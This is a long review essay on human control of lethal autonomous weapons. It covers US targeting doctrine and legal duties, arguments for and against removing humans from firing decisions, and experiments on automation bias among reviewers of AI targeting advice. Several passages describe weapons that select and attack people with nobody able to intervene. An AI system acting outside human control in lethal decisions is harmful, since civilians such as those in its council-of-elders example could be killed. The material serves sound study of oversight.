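# Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Understanding of Local Populations

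## Who decides to fire, and what they know of the place

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and armed forces still disagree about what role people should have in using them. A person might approve every attack, step in only when something goes wrong, or leave the choice of target to the weapon. Whoever or whatever chooses the target must also tell fighters from civilians, often in a society that nobody in the process knows well, and the people there may not accept force that arrives from far away. These questions are current. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the United States wants a new four-star headquarters for its scattered drone programmes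 to reach initial operation by 1 October 2027.

Suppose an aircraft's camera shows a dozen men, a few with rifles, gathering beside three pickup trucks on a dirt road. The picture has no sound, and the men will probably drive off within minutes. They could be fighters on their way to an attack, or elders and their relatives who have come to settle a quarrel over land in a district where men routinely carry rifles. A person or a machine has to identify them before anyone fires.

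### One attack, step by step

Under the Department of Defense's (2018) doctrine for joint targeting, the United States armed forces handle a fleeting target like this one in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. That edition is the newest open to the public, although *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, mentions revisions in September 2024 and April 2026.

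In the find step, a sensor detects the gathering and analysts classify it. They may call it a potential target, or keep watching because they cannot tell. If they decide it is not a target, they either drop it or put it on the no-strike list.

The fix step establishes where the men are and what they are. It mainly produces "positive identification", which the Department defines as identification from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. The techniques it lists are visual recognition, electronic sensors, friend-or-foe systems and other "physics-based" means. These suit aircraft, ships and tanks, which have known shapes and give off known signals. A man with a rifle has no transponder, so somebody has to identify him largely by interpreting how he looks and what he does.

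Tracking keeps the men in view. If the trucks disappear behind a ridge, the crew will probably have to fix their position again, and perhaps find them again.

The decision to fire comes in the fourth step, which American officers call "target". Staff check the men against the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and the law of war. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Where civilians are at risk, the Department does not allow the decision to rest on a mechanical or numerical process alone. Cases with high expected civilian harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

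At the engage step, the crew receives the order, and checks on the target's identity continue throughout the attack. The assess step first establishes whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. Harm to civilians is assessed in a later phase. A single aircraft that carries both a camera and a missile can complete all six steps quickly by itself, with what the Department calls a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval.

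Three legal duties bear on the decision to fire. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes the core of this duty from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, in its collection *Practice Relating to Rule 1*. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, requires the commander to avoid or limit an attack's unintended effects on civilians, and under the Protocol it also requires doing everything feasible to verify the target. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC (2020) also draws its list of rules on attacks from customary law, which binds states that have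 not joined the treaty.

All three duties depend on facts about people. The first depends on whether the men are fighters, and the second on who else is standing near them. For the third, which checks are feasible depends on how long the camera can stay and whom the crew can ask.

Moving a person from in the loop to on it, or out of it, changes the six steps unevenly.

| Step | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person out of the loop |
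| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | An analyst or software spots the gathering | The weapon's sensors spot it while a supervisor watches | The weapon's sensors spot it; nobody need be watching |
| Fix | A person identifies the men, or accepts what software reports | The weapon classifies the men; the supervisor can disagree | The weapon classifies the men against a description that people wrote before launch |
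| Track | A crew or software follows the trucks | The weapon follows them; the supervisor has that long to think | The weapon follows them |
| Target | A person selects these men and approves the attack | People set limits beforehand; the weapon selects these men | People set limits beforehand; the weapon selects, and nobody reviews the choice |
| Engage | The weapon attacks only after a yes | The weapon attacks unless it receives a no | The weapon attacks, and nobody can stop it |
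| Assess | A person judges the result before approving another attack | The supervisor judges whether to let the weapon go on | People learn the result afterwards, if at all |

The first two columns differ most in what happens if the operator is distracted or the radio link fails. A weapon with a person in the loop does not attack, but one with a person on the loop does, unless its engineers built it to break off. Removing the person altogether also means that legal checks happen earlier, because staff have to judge the likely harm to civilians before launch, when nobody has seen the gathering that the weapon might attack.

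Software can do much of the work in the first three steps in every column, so a person who approves an attack may be approving an identification that a machine made.

According to NDTV, the revised American doctrine of April 2026 describes "human in the loop" as current practice and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

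### How the loops match the American categories

American policy did not require a human in the loop before the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, although many people believe that it has such a requirement. The phrase appeared nowhere in the earlier policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still sorts weapons by who selects the target.

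A semi-autonomous weapon, the nearest match to a person in the loop, engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Software may still search for, identify and rank targets and time the shot, and a homing missile may steer itself onto the target after launch. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates operator supervision with a human on the loop, and full autonomy with a human out of it. An American official who speaks of autonomous weapons may therefore mean weapons that an operator is watching and can switch off.

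Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what counts as a target the operator has "selected". A "specific target group" counts, and the Department's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class, such as a model of tank, does not. By the same reasoning, an operator who picks out the dozen men on the dirt road has selected a target. If the operator instead sends a weapon to attack armed men beside trucks, the weapon selects the target, because the operator has only described a class.

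Even this distinction can blur as time passes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, considers a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is then unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to hunt for individual tanks, and who would be responsible for an unlawful attack if they did. The problem is worse with men who have driven off in three pickups, because nothing about a pickup shows that it belonged to the group.

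The categories also depend on how an armed force uses a weapon. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, which the American defence company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. Someone who looked only at the drone's technical capacity could put it in the wrong category.

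In 2023 the Department dropped "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the same directive defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The change therefore does not allow an AI system to serve as the operator, though Sheehan (2025), in *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons*, took it as a possible step towards AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The directive's general standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is much looser. The Congressional Research Service reads it as requiring human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, but not manual control.

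A crew flies a remotely piloted aircraft, commonly called a drone, and releases its weapons from a distance, perhaps from another continent. A person decides to fire, just as in a crewed cockpit, so the distance alone does not make the aircraft an autonomous weapon. The same aircraft can also have autonomy if engineers give it software that selects targets.

Decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons either. They find, rank or recommend targets and leave approval to people, and the directive covers only weapon systems. The rules for autonomous weapons would therefore not apply to software that picked the dozen men out of thousands of hours of video, even though it would do more to bring about their deaths than the missile's guidance system. Just Security raises a similar worry about AI agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps, which do not clearly fit the American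 categories.

### What the people in the process know

A person in the loop may still misread what the camera shows, and there are two different things that such a person may lack.

Local knowledge consists of facts about a place and its people, such as which building is a school. In 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. Any neighbour could have identified the building as a school, and a public map might have shown it too. Some targeting experts hope for an automated system that would check targets against sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. At least some local knowledge can therefore be stored in a database, provided that someone keeps it up to date.

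Cultural understanding is the ability to interpret what people's speech, dress and conduct mean in their own society, and it is harder to look up. In parts of rural Afghanistan and the Pakistani borderlands, men have long carried rifles for protection, and elders settle disputes in an assembly called a *jirga*, often in the open air. A viewer who doesn't know this may assume that an armed gathering is a group of fighters, when it could be a council. Knowing the custom shows only that a council is possible, and it takes someone who knows the village to say that the elders planned to hear a land case that morning.

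A call for "more humans" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean more remote reviewers, such as a second analyst, a lawyer or a senior officer at the fourth step. It can also mean more people who know the society, such as linguists, anthropologists or officers from the country itself, or more troops among the population, who could walk up to the trucks and ask questions.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily add knowledge of the society or presence on the ground. If ten people in Nevada watch the same silent video and none of them has heard of a *jirga*, their agreement is worth little more than one person's opinion. Someone who knows the society could join them and help interpret the video, but there would still be nobody at the scene. Troops on the ground may patrol a valley for a year without learning its language, but they can stop a truck and look inside, at some risk to themselves and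 to the people in it.

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, and commanders asked for people who could explain those societies. The Army and Marine Corps issued a new counterinsurgency manual in 2006 that emphasized culture, and the Army soon sent social scientists out with its brigades under a programme called the Human Terrain System. While the military was trying to understand the population better, the Air Force shifted more of its surveillance and strikes to Predator and Reaper aircraft, which crews flew by satellite link from bases in the United States.

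Distance might reduce accuracy, if a remote crew or a machine mistakes a council for a war party. It might also reduce legitimacy, the acceptance of force as rightful, either among the people under the aircraft or among publics elsewhere. A strike that kills only fighters may still enrage local people who see a foreign power killing at no risk to itself, and a sharper camera would not change that. In its 2018 doctrine, the Department of Defense warned that even carefully applied force can turn public opinion and damage efforts to gain legitimacy. Researchers therefore have to ask the people concerned whether they accepted an attack, because evidence that the attackers identified their targets correctly cannot show this.

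## Arguments for more human decisions and for fewer

Most arguments for taking people out of the decision to fire start from how badly people make it, while arguments for keeping them in usually start from something machines lack. Writers on both sides tend to picture a soldier face to face with a possible enemy. But the person who approves an attack may be watching video on another continent, so an argument that holds for the soldier may not apply to them.

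### Calm machines and tired soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for fewer human decisions, notably in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argued that soldiers break the law of war partly because they are frightened, angry or bent on revenge. A machine has no such emotions and need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot first. Arkin thought that if engineers could also write the law's rules into its software, a machine could in time follow them better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.

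Many opponents accept that comparison as the right test. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, acknowledged in 2013 that states might even have a duty to use such machines if they could comply with the law better than people. But calm prevents only some errors. It would not stop a machine from attacking a land council that it had mistaken for a war party, and holding fire helps only if the machine can learn something while it waits. A remote crew is in no danger either, so an aircraft flown from Nevada already offers part of what Arkin wanted from a machine.

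In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger from affecting his judgment. Real soldiers fall far short of this and cannot improve much, he says, while sensors and software keep getting better. He concludes that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

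Much of his evidence concerns people under strain. Simulated combat with little sleep impaired the attention, memory and reasoning of experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than drunkenness or sedatives would have. In another experiment, anxiety nearly doubled police officers' error rate in deciding whether to shoot, to almost one in five. Training seems to help little. When naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in a simulation, the experienced ones showed the same biases as the trainees.

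This kind of strain is a weaker argument against relying on a remote reviewer who is not under fire, but remote reviewers still make other errors. Heller cites a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The investigating general attributed it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Even so, evidence of poor human judgment does not show that machines judge well. Heller's figures for machines come from easier tasks. One system sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95% accuracy, and another recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Neither task involved determining whether a person holding a weapon was a fighter. Heller also insists that an autonomous weapon makes no decisions and only carries out the targeting rules that people gave it. If he is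 right, those people's biases can pass into the rules, and a mistake that one tired soldier would have made once could recur in every attack.

### Lawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught at the US Naval War College, disputed the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently illegal in *Out of the Loop*. They separated the law on weapons from the law on how armed forces use them. Some weapons, such as biological ones, are always unlawful, and so is any weapon that nobody can aim at a lawful target. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier could use it to murder a prisoner. Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were lawful in 1991 against troops in open desert but not against cities.

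So, they argue, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could be lawful in some places. A force could use it against tanks in a remote desert, or launch it from warships on the high seas far from shipping lanes, because no civilians would be there. A ban on all such weapons would therefore forbid some lawful attacks.

Schmitt and Thurnher make clear that the permission is narrow. A weapon intended for attacks on people in cities would have to distinguish fighters from civilians, or it would be unlawful in itself. The desert weapon would need limits on where it could go and arguably on how long it could stay, since few places remain empty of civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect machines to have trouble judging proportionality. A machine could estimate civilian deaths using methods armed forces already have, but the value of destroying a command post depends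 on how the war is going and falls once the enemy is in disarray. Their argument refutes the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, but it offers little to a commander in a counterinsurgency, whose enemies live among civilians.

They make a further legal argument that does apply to the village. They say the law cannot hold a machine to a higher standard than a weapon that people operate, and people have made terrible mistakes. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. In 1988 the computers of the warship USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

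Better use of instruments might have prevented the second disaster, because a computer can measure whether an aircraft is climbing, though no instrument measures whether a man with a rifle is a fighter.

### Speed, lost links and staffing

Schmitt and Thurnher expect military need to take people out of the loop, even if lawyers would prefer otherwise. An enemy can jam or hack the link between a crew and its aircraft, making a weapon that depends on the crew useless. Combat between automated forces may also become too fast for people to follow, so that a side that waits for human approval loses the initiative. Human operators are also expensive, and Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that operating one Predator takes at least 55 people. They infer that the United States will probably stop having a person approve lethal attacks.

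The strength of the case for fewer human decisions depends on the target. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which has nobody on board. People have longer to decide whether to attack a dozen men talking beside their trucks, even if the men will soon drive away. Engineers can design a weapon to abort an attack when it loses its communications link, but its owner will lose more attacks this way as jamming spreads. Autonomous weapons would also need fewer staff, but the staff they replace include intelligence analysts, some of whom might have noticed that the men were holding a council.

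### Moving the decision to before launch

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, written for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) questions the choice between more human decisions and fewer. He points out that people design an autonomous weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to activate it. In that sense a human is always in the loop, and weapons differ in how early people make the last decision. He concludes that the Pentagon should worry less about what an operator can do after activating a weapon and spell out what people must do beforehand.

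His proposal has four parts, which he calls certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Armed forces would train and certify everyone who plans attacks with these weapons. Once a certified staff had planned a lawful attack, its commander would have exercised enough judgment to launch it. Deveraux warns against reserving the power to launch for needlessly senior officers. He suggests a few general restrictions, such as on types of target, but thinks sweeping ones would limit the weapons' use. Units would therefore have to set most of the limits for each mission, using a checklist. If a weapon attacked something it should not have, an investigation would follow, and armed forces might record the mishap in a shared database, as they already do with aviation accidents.

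The role people must play then depends on the mission. Deveraux examines three missions: hunting critical targets, defending against missiles and denying ground to an enemy. In each he finds precedents for leaving part of the killing to machines. He counts missile defence as teamwork between people and machines, because everyone accepts that it has to be quick. For denying ground, the precedent is the mine, which armies have long laid and left unattended. Heller reaches a similar position on legal grounds, as he would rather have people certify a weapon in advance than control each attack.

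But a decision made before launch cannot account for what happens afterwards. A staff may plan an attack on armed men in a valley where civilians never gather, and the elders may call a council there the next morning. A certified staff may also understand its weapon thoroughly but know nothing about the valley. Mines are an awkward precedent for the same reason. Most states, though not the United States, have banned anti-personnel mines, which cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

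### Reading what people intend

*Losing Humanity* (2012), the Human Rights Watch report that Schmitt and Thurnher were answering, argued that a machine could not meet the duty of distinction. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so an attacker has to work out who is hostile from how people behave. The report argued that this means judging people's intentions, which requires some understanding of their emotions, and that only a being with emotions can have that understanding. It therefore called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

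In its example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register only two armed people and a third running towards it.

Heller replies that, under the law, whether someone may be attacked depends mostly on conduct. A uniform makes a soldier a lawful target whatever he is thinking. Soldiers surrender by recognised signs, such as raised hands or a white flag, and an enemy who sees the sign must spare them even if he suspects a trick. Civilians lose their protection when they take a direct part in the fighting, which the ICRC defines by hostile acts, such as firing or marking targets for others.

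On this view, the soldier in the example mainly has to tell whether the guns are real, and machines are good at recognising objects. If the toys look too realistic to tell, the mother's words may settle the question, and a machine may know her language when the soldier does not. Heller thinks the human has the advantage only if the guns look real and her words are unclear. He then makes the example more realistic by supposing that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend killed. He thinks this soldier is very likely to make a fatal mistake.

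This works well for uniforms and open acts of war but badly for people who are merely armed. The dozen men on the dirt road are not shooting at anyone, so neither a person nor a machine has a hostile act to recognise. Under the ICRC's guidance, they could still be lawful targets if their continuing role were to fight for an armed group. Carrying a rifle does not establish that role, so somebody has to infer it. Human Rights Watch was right that the inference is difficult, but it overestimated how much shared emotion helps. A viewer may understand a mother's fear without knowing what it means when men in that district bring rifles to a meeting.

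### An illustration: what a carried rifle shows

Suppose that 5% of the groups a force observes in some district are fighters, and that 90% of fighter groups visibly carry rifles. These figures are invented. How far should the sight of rifles raise the suspicion that a group consists of fighters? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

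P(fighters | rifles) = (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ [(0.90 × 0.05) + (*c* × 0.95)]

Here *c* is the share of civilian groups that also carry rifles. The table covers 1,000 observed groups, 50 of fighters and 950 of civilians, for two values of *c*.

| | 2% of civilian groups carry rifles | 30% of civilian groups carry rifles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter groups with rifles | 45 | 45 |
| Civilian groups with rifles | 19 | 285 |
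| All groups with rifles | 64 | 330 |
| Chance that a group with rifles is a fighter group | about 70% | about 14% |

The two columns differ only in the civilians' habits. The fighters behave identically, and the camera shows the same picture. A reviewer who assumed the 2% figure in a district where the true figure was 30% would feel fairly confident but be wrong in about six cases out of seven.

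A sharper camera would hardly help. Even if rifles were visible in every fighter group instead of 90% of them, the chance in the second column would rise only to about 15%. Knowing *c*, which is a piece of local knowledge, is more useful, and it improves a person's estimate and a program's by the same amount. It shows that the rifles of the men on the road are weak evidence, so the force needs some other sign to identify them before it attacks.

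Heller describes errors with the same structure. In one hypothetical case, taken from a RAND Corporation report, a commander learns that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof, and he destroys a matching Jeep with civilians inside. Most cars in the area fit that description, but he never asked how common it was. Heller also says that the Americans who attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 took its arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in that region.

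Neither column is enough to decide whether to attack. Even at 70%, three in ten of the groups with rifles would be civilians, and somebody has to judge whether that is too many.

### Dignity, responsibility and moral skill

Some people would object to machines killing people even if the machines never misidentified anyone. Heyns held that taking a life is so grave that a human should make the decision anew each time. In his view, a machine cannot understand what it is doing, so when it selects a person it treats him as an object. He concluded that a machine may wrong the person it kills even if it is more accurate than a human.

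Heller answers that this argument from dignity would condemn much of modern war. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet does not consider its victims individually, nor do gunners who return fire at a position found by radar. He says most drone killings have been "signature strikes" on groups of men whose conduct fitted a pattern but whose names were unknown. The victim of a missile usually cannot tell whether a person or a program launched it. Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who puts dignity above all consequences, but he doubts that many people would accept more civilian deaths to protect it.

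Someone who makes the dignity argument can accept Heller's examples and object to those attacks too. If dignity requires someone to consider the particular person before killing him, a human in the loop is not enough, because a remote reviewer who approves a strike on an unnamed group has not met that requirement.

In a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone is answerable for wrongful deaths, and that people are answerable only for what they could foresee or control. A commander and a programmer may both be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon will attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

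Lawyers have proposed ways to close this gap. Commanders could be held responsible for the decision to activate a weapon, or states could pay for the harm under a system of "war torts" without proof that any individual was guilty. Heller thinks the gap is greatly exaggerated and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in criminal responsibility. Requiring a person's approval formally closes the gap, but the reviewer may have only seconds to decide and no independent way to check what the software reports, and may be inclined to trust it because of automation bias. The reviewer can then be blamed even though the approval gave no one control.

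The philosopher Shannon Vallor fears that soldiers will lose moral skill if machines take over the decisions. She argued in 2013 that people learn to judge when force is right by practising under others who judge well. With less practice, armed forces would end up with nobody fit to supervise the machines. One may reply that practice does not always improve judgement. Experience had not made the naval officers in Heller's example immune to bias, and people improve mainly when they find out that they were wrong. Remote crews may never learn whom they killed, and they get much more practice at watching a screen than at judging people.

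In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that the calm Arkin values in machines is a reason to object to them. They observe that history's worst killings often depended on orderly procedures that sorted people into categories and spared the killers from thinking about them. These procedures made the killers value their victims less and weakened the killers' own sense of agency. Autonomous weapons also kill by category and procedure, so Renic and Schwarz expect them to have the same effects, along with a loss of restraint.

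The parallel is limited because in many of those killings the policy was to kill civilians, whereas a weapon's programmers may sincerely try to spare them. Schmitt and Thurnher add that passion has also driven mass killings, and cite Rwanda and the Balkans. The parallel is closer when it concerns procedure, but then it applies to people as well as machines, since an officer who approves names or groups from a list all day is also following a procedure.

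The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that replacing soldiers with machines makes it easier for a democracy to go to war, because fewer of its own soldiers die. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had this effect, so it is really an objection to modern war. The objection does not depend on who decides to fire, since remotely piloted aircraft spare their crews in the same way even though a person approves every shot.

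### Which human is in control?

Williams (2021), an international relations scholar at Durham University, argues in *Locating LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) that people don't agree on what "the human" means, although these arguments assume they do. He begins with meaningful human control, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. He argues that nobody can say whether control is meaningful without knowing what it is for, and that this depends on some idea of what a human being is and what a human life requires. People who debate control rarely state that idea.

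Williams then tries to show that writers on human control assume a particular kind of human, drawn from modern Western thought. This human is a rational individual who holds rights, weighs costs against benefits and is by implication white and male. People who understand the world in other ways are not counted as having relevant knowledge. They include the communities that are most likely to face autonomous weapons and that already know most about living under drones. Williams concludes that debates on human control exclude these people from the "human" whose control is at issue, and that they will have no say in where armed forces send the weapons, how the weapons operate or who answers for the results.

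Williams bases his argument on a survey of what scholars and officials have written. Specialists in strategy want experts in deterrence and arms races to have control, and they learned those subjects from the Cold War. Williams objects that for most of the past 250 years Western states used force quite differently, above all in colonial conquest. Lawyers assume that an individual obeys or breaks rules and is held responsible under the law, but the states most likely to use the weapons largely write and enforce that law. Some engineers value unemotional calculation so highly that their ideal human resembles a machine.

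Researchers studying public opinion mostly asked Americans or other Westerners. Williams found no interest in asking people who had lived under drones what rules they would set, which tasks they would leave to a machine or how much military advantage they would give up for more control.

Heller cites Williams to support his attack on the ideal soldier, and he wants to replace that ideal with a machine that performs better than real people. But on Williams's account, engineers who value calm calculation above everything have built the machine to the same ideal, so it would lack whatever that ideal leaves out.

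Williams also challenges the idea that each person is a separate individual. In Daoist and Confucian thought, the Indian philosophy of Advaita, and the thought of indigenous Andean peoples, a person has moral standing through relationships with other people and, in some of these traditions, with the dead and the natural world. Someone who thinks this way might say that a strike on a council of elders destroys more than a death count measures, and might not see the conviction of one officer in a foreign court as justice.

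Williams takes no position on whether autonomous weapons are a form of colonialism, does not ask states to hand control to somebody else, and does not predict what the affected communities would say. He thinks only fieldwork could establish their views, and he wants those communities to lead it. He also wants scholars to study the colonial history of Western force, draw on non-Western philosophies, and question the belief that Western technology shows Western superiority.

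One difficulty is that governments outside the West have argued from the existing law of war in the United Nations talks. Brazil, Sri Lanka, Cuba and South Africa have done so, as has Venezuela on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Williams sees this as a sign of how little room the debate leaves for other ways of thinking. But these governments may simply find the law useful, and a survey of documents cannot show which explanation is right, or whether a government represents the villagers the aircraft fly over.

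A second objection is that the law has good reason to judge people as individuals. The principle of distinction protects people who are not fighting, whoever their relatives are. An analyst who judged people by their relationships could end up treating a fighter's whole family as the enemy. Williams says he wants to widen the present debate rather than replace it, but he does not explain how a relational view would keep this protection.

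His argument applies to a remote human reviewer as much as to a machine. Many of his examples of exclusion come from drone warfare, where people flew the aircraft and released the weapons. A reviewer in Nevada and a program written in California may both assume that anyone carrying a rifle is a fighter. Requiring the reviewer's approval satisfies a rule on human control without adding any knowledge from people in the district.

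Someone from the district could tell the reviewer, or the programmer, that 30% of civilian groups carry rifles. This might improve accuracy, so that fewer councils come under attack. But it would answer only part of Williams's complaint, because outsiders would still have chosen which behaviour to treat as suspicious and how sure to be before killing, without giving local people a say.

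## Experiments on judging strangers and checking machines

Requiring a person's approval helps most if that person catches the machine's mistakes. Reviewers can accept a wrong output that they could have checked (automation bias) or, like the crew of the *Vincennes*, reject a correct one (algorithm aversion). Warning reviewers not to trust software may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so an experiment has to measure both.

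### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's by comparing its features with a guide. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. After they answered, a "team member" usually offered an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

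Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The fall at the upper end is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background, and only 25 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. Changing an answer can also be the right choice, since the advice may be correct, so Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at how often a change corrected an error and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were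 corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

A bigger difficulty is that members of the public could hardly do the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so some of what looks like over-reliance was probably sensible.

Participants also deferred to human advisers. Those who got every practice round right changed only 18% of their answers on an AI's advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. But when the adviser was a fully trained human analyst, people changed about 24% of their answers regardless of how good they were at the task. This weakens the case for adding a second reviewer to make strikes safer, because a skilled first reviewer may defer to a colleague more readily than to a program.

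### What West Point changes

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They sorted participants' responses to an AI's advice into four outcomes to separate over-reliance from under-reliance.

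| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant changed the answer to match | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Participant did not | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide. In the harder rounds, an identifying feature was completely hidden, so a participant who followed wrong advice might have tried to check it.

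The cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of all rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. In rounds where the AI gave wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for sex, age, practice scores, AI background, and attitudes to AI.

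Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and the public showed algorithm aversion almost equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds respectively. They concluded that people discount good advice much more often than they accept bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their algorithm aversion.

That conclusion is doubtful. The number of rounds Kahn and colleagues report is about what we would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would then count as averse. The AI was right in roughly half the rounds, so a figure of 44% means that cadets kept their first answer more than four times in five when the AI was right. They had got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of them probably had nothing to correct.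 Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of a machine from confidence in one's first answer.

The result on automation bias is sturdier, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suspect the cadets' training, which covers AI and military decision-making. Cadets scored 0.41 on the scale of AI background, against 0.25 for the public, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Yet neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues controlled for which group a participant belonged to. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides their courses, including how the academy selected them and perhaps how hard they try on a military task. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before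 the cadets did.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as for one described as still in training. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their trust to a system's reliability. But the researchers chose the adviser's right and wrong answers at random under both descriptions, so the description the cadets relied on carried no information about its accuracy. In a real headquarters, trusting a system because it is described as tested would help only if someone had tested it on the sort of people it was now watching.

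The task also leaves out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert. If software failed to flag a school beside a naval base, people could make such an error without accepting any bad advice. Real software may be harder to check because it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

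### Approving a strike

No guide settles whether a strike is worth the civilians it may kill, whereas markings can show whose aircraft it is. Yahli Shereshevsky, a lawyer at the University of Haifa, studied the approval of such strikes with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a targeting system in military use and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

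*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, which he says many lawyers and ethicists assume without testing. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

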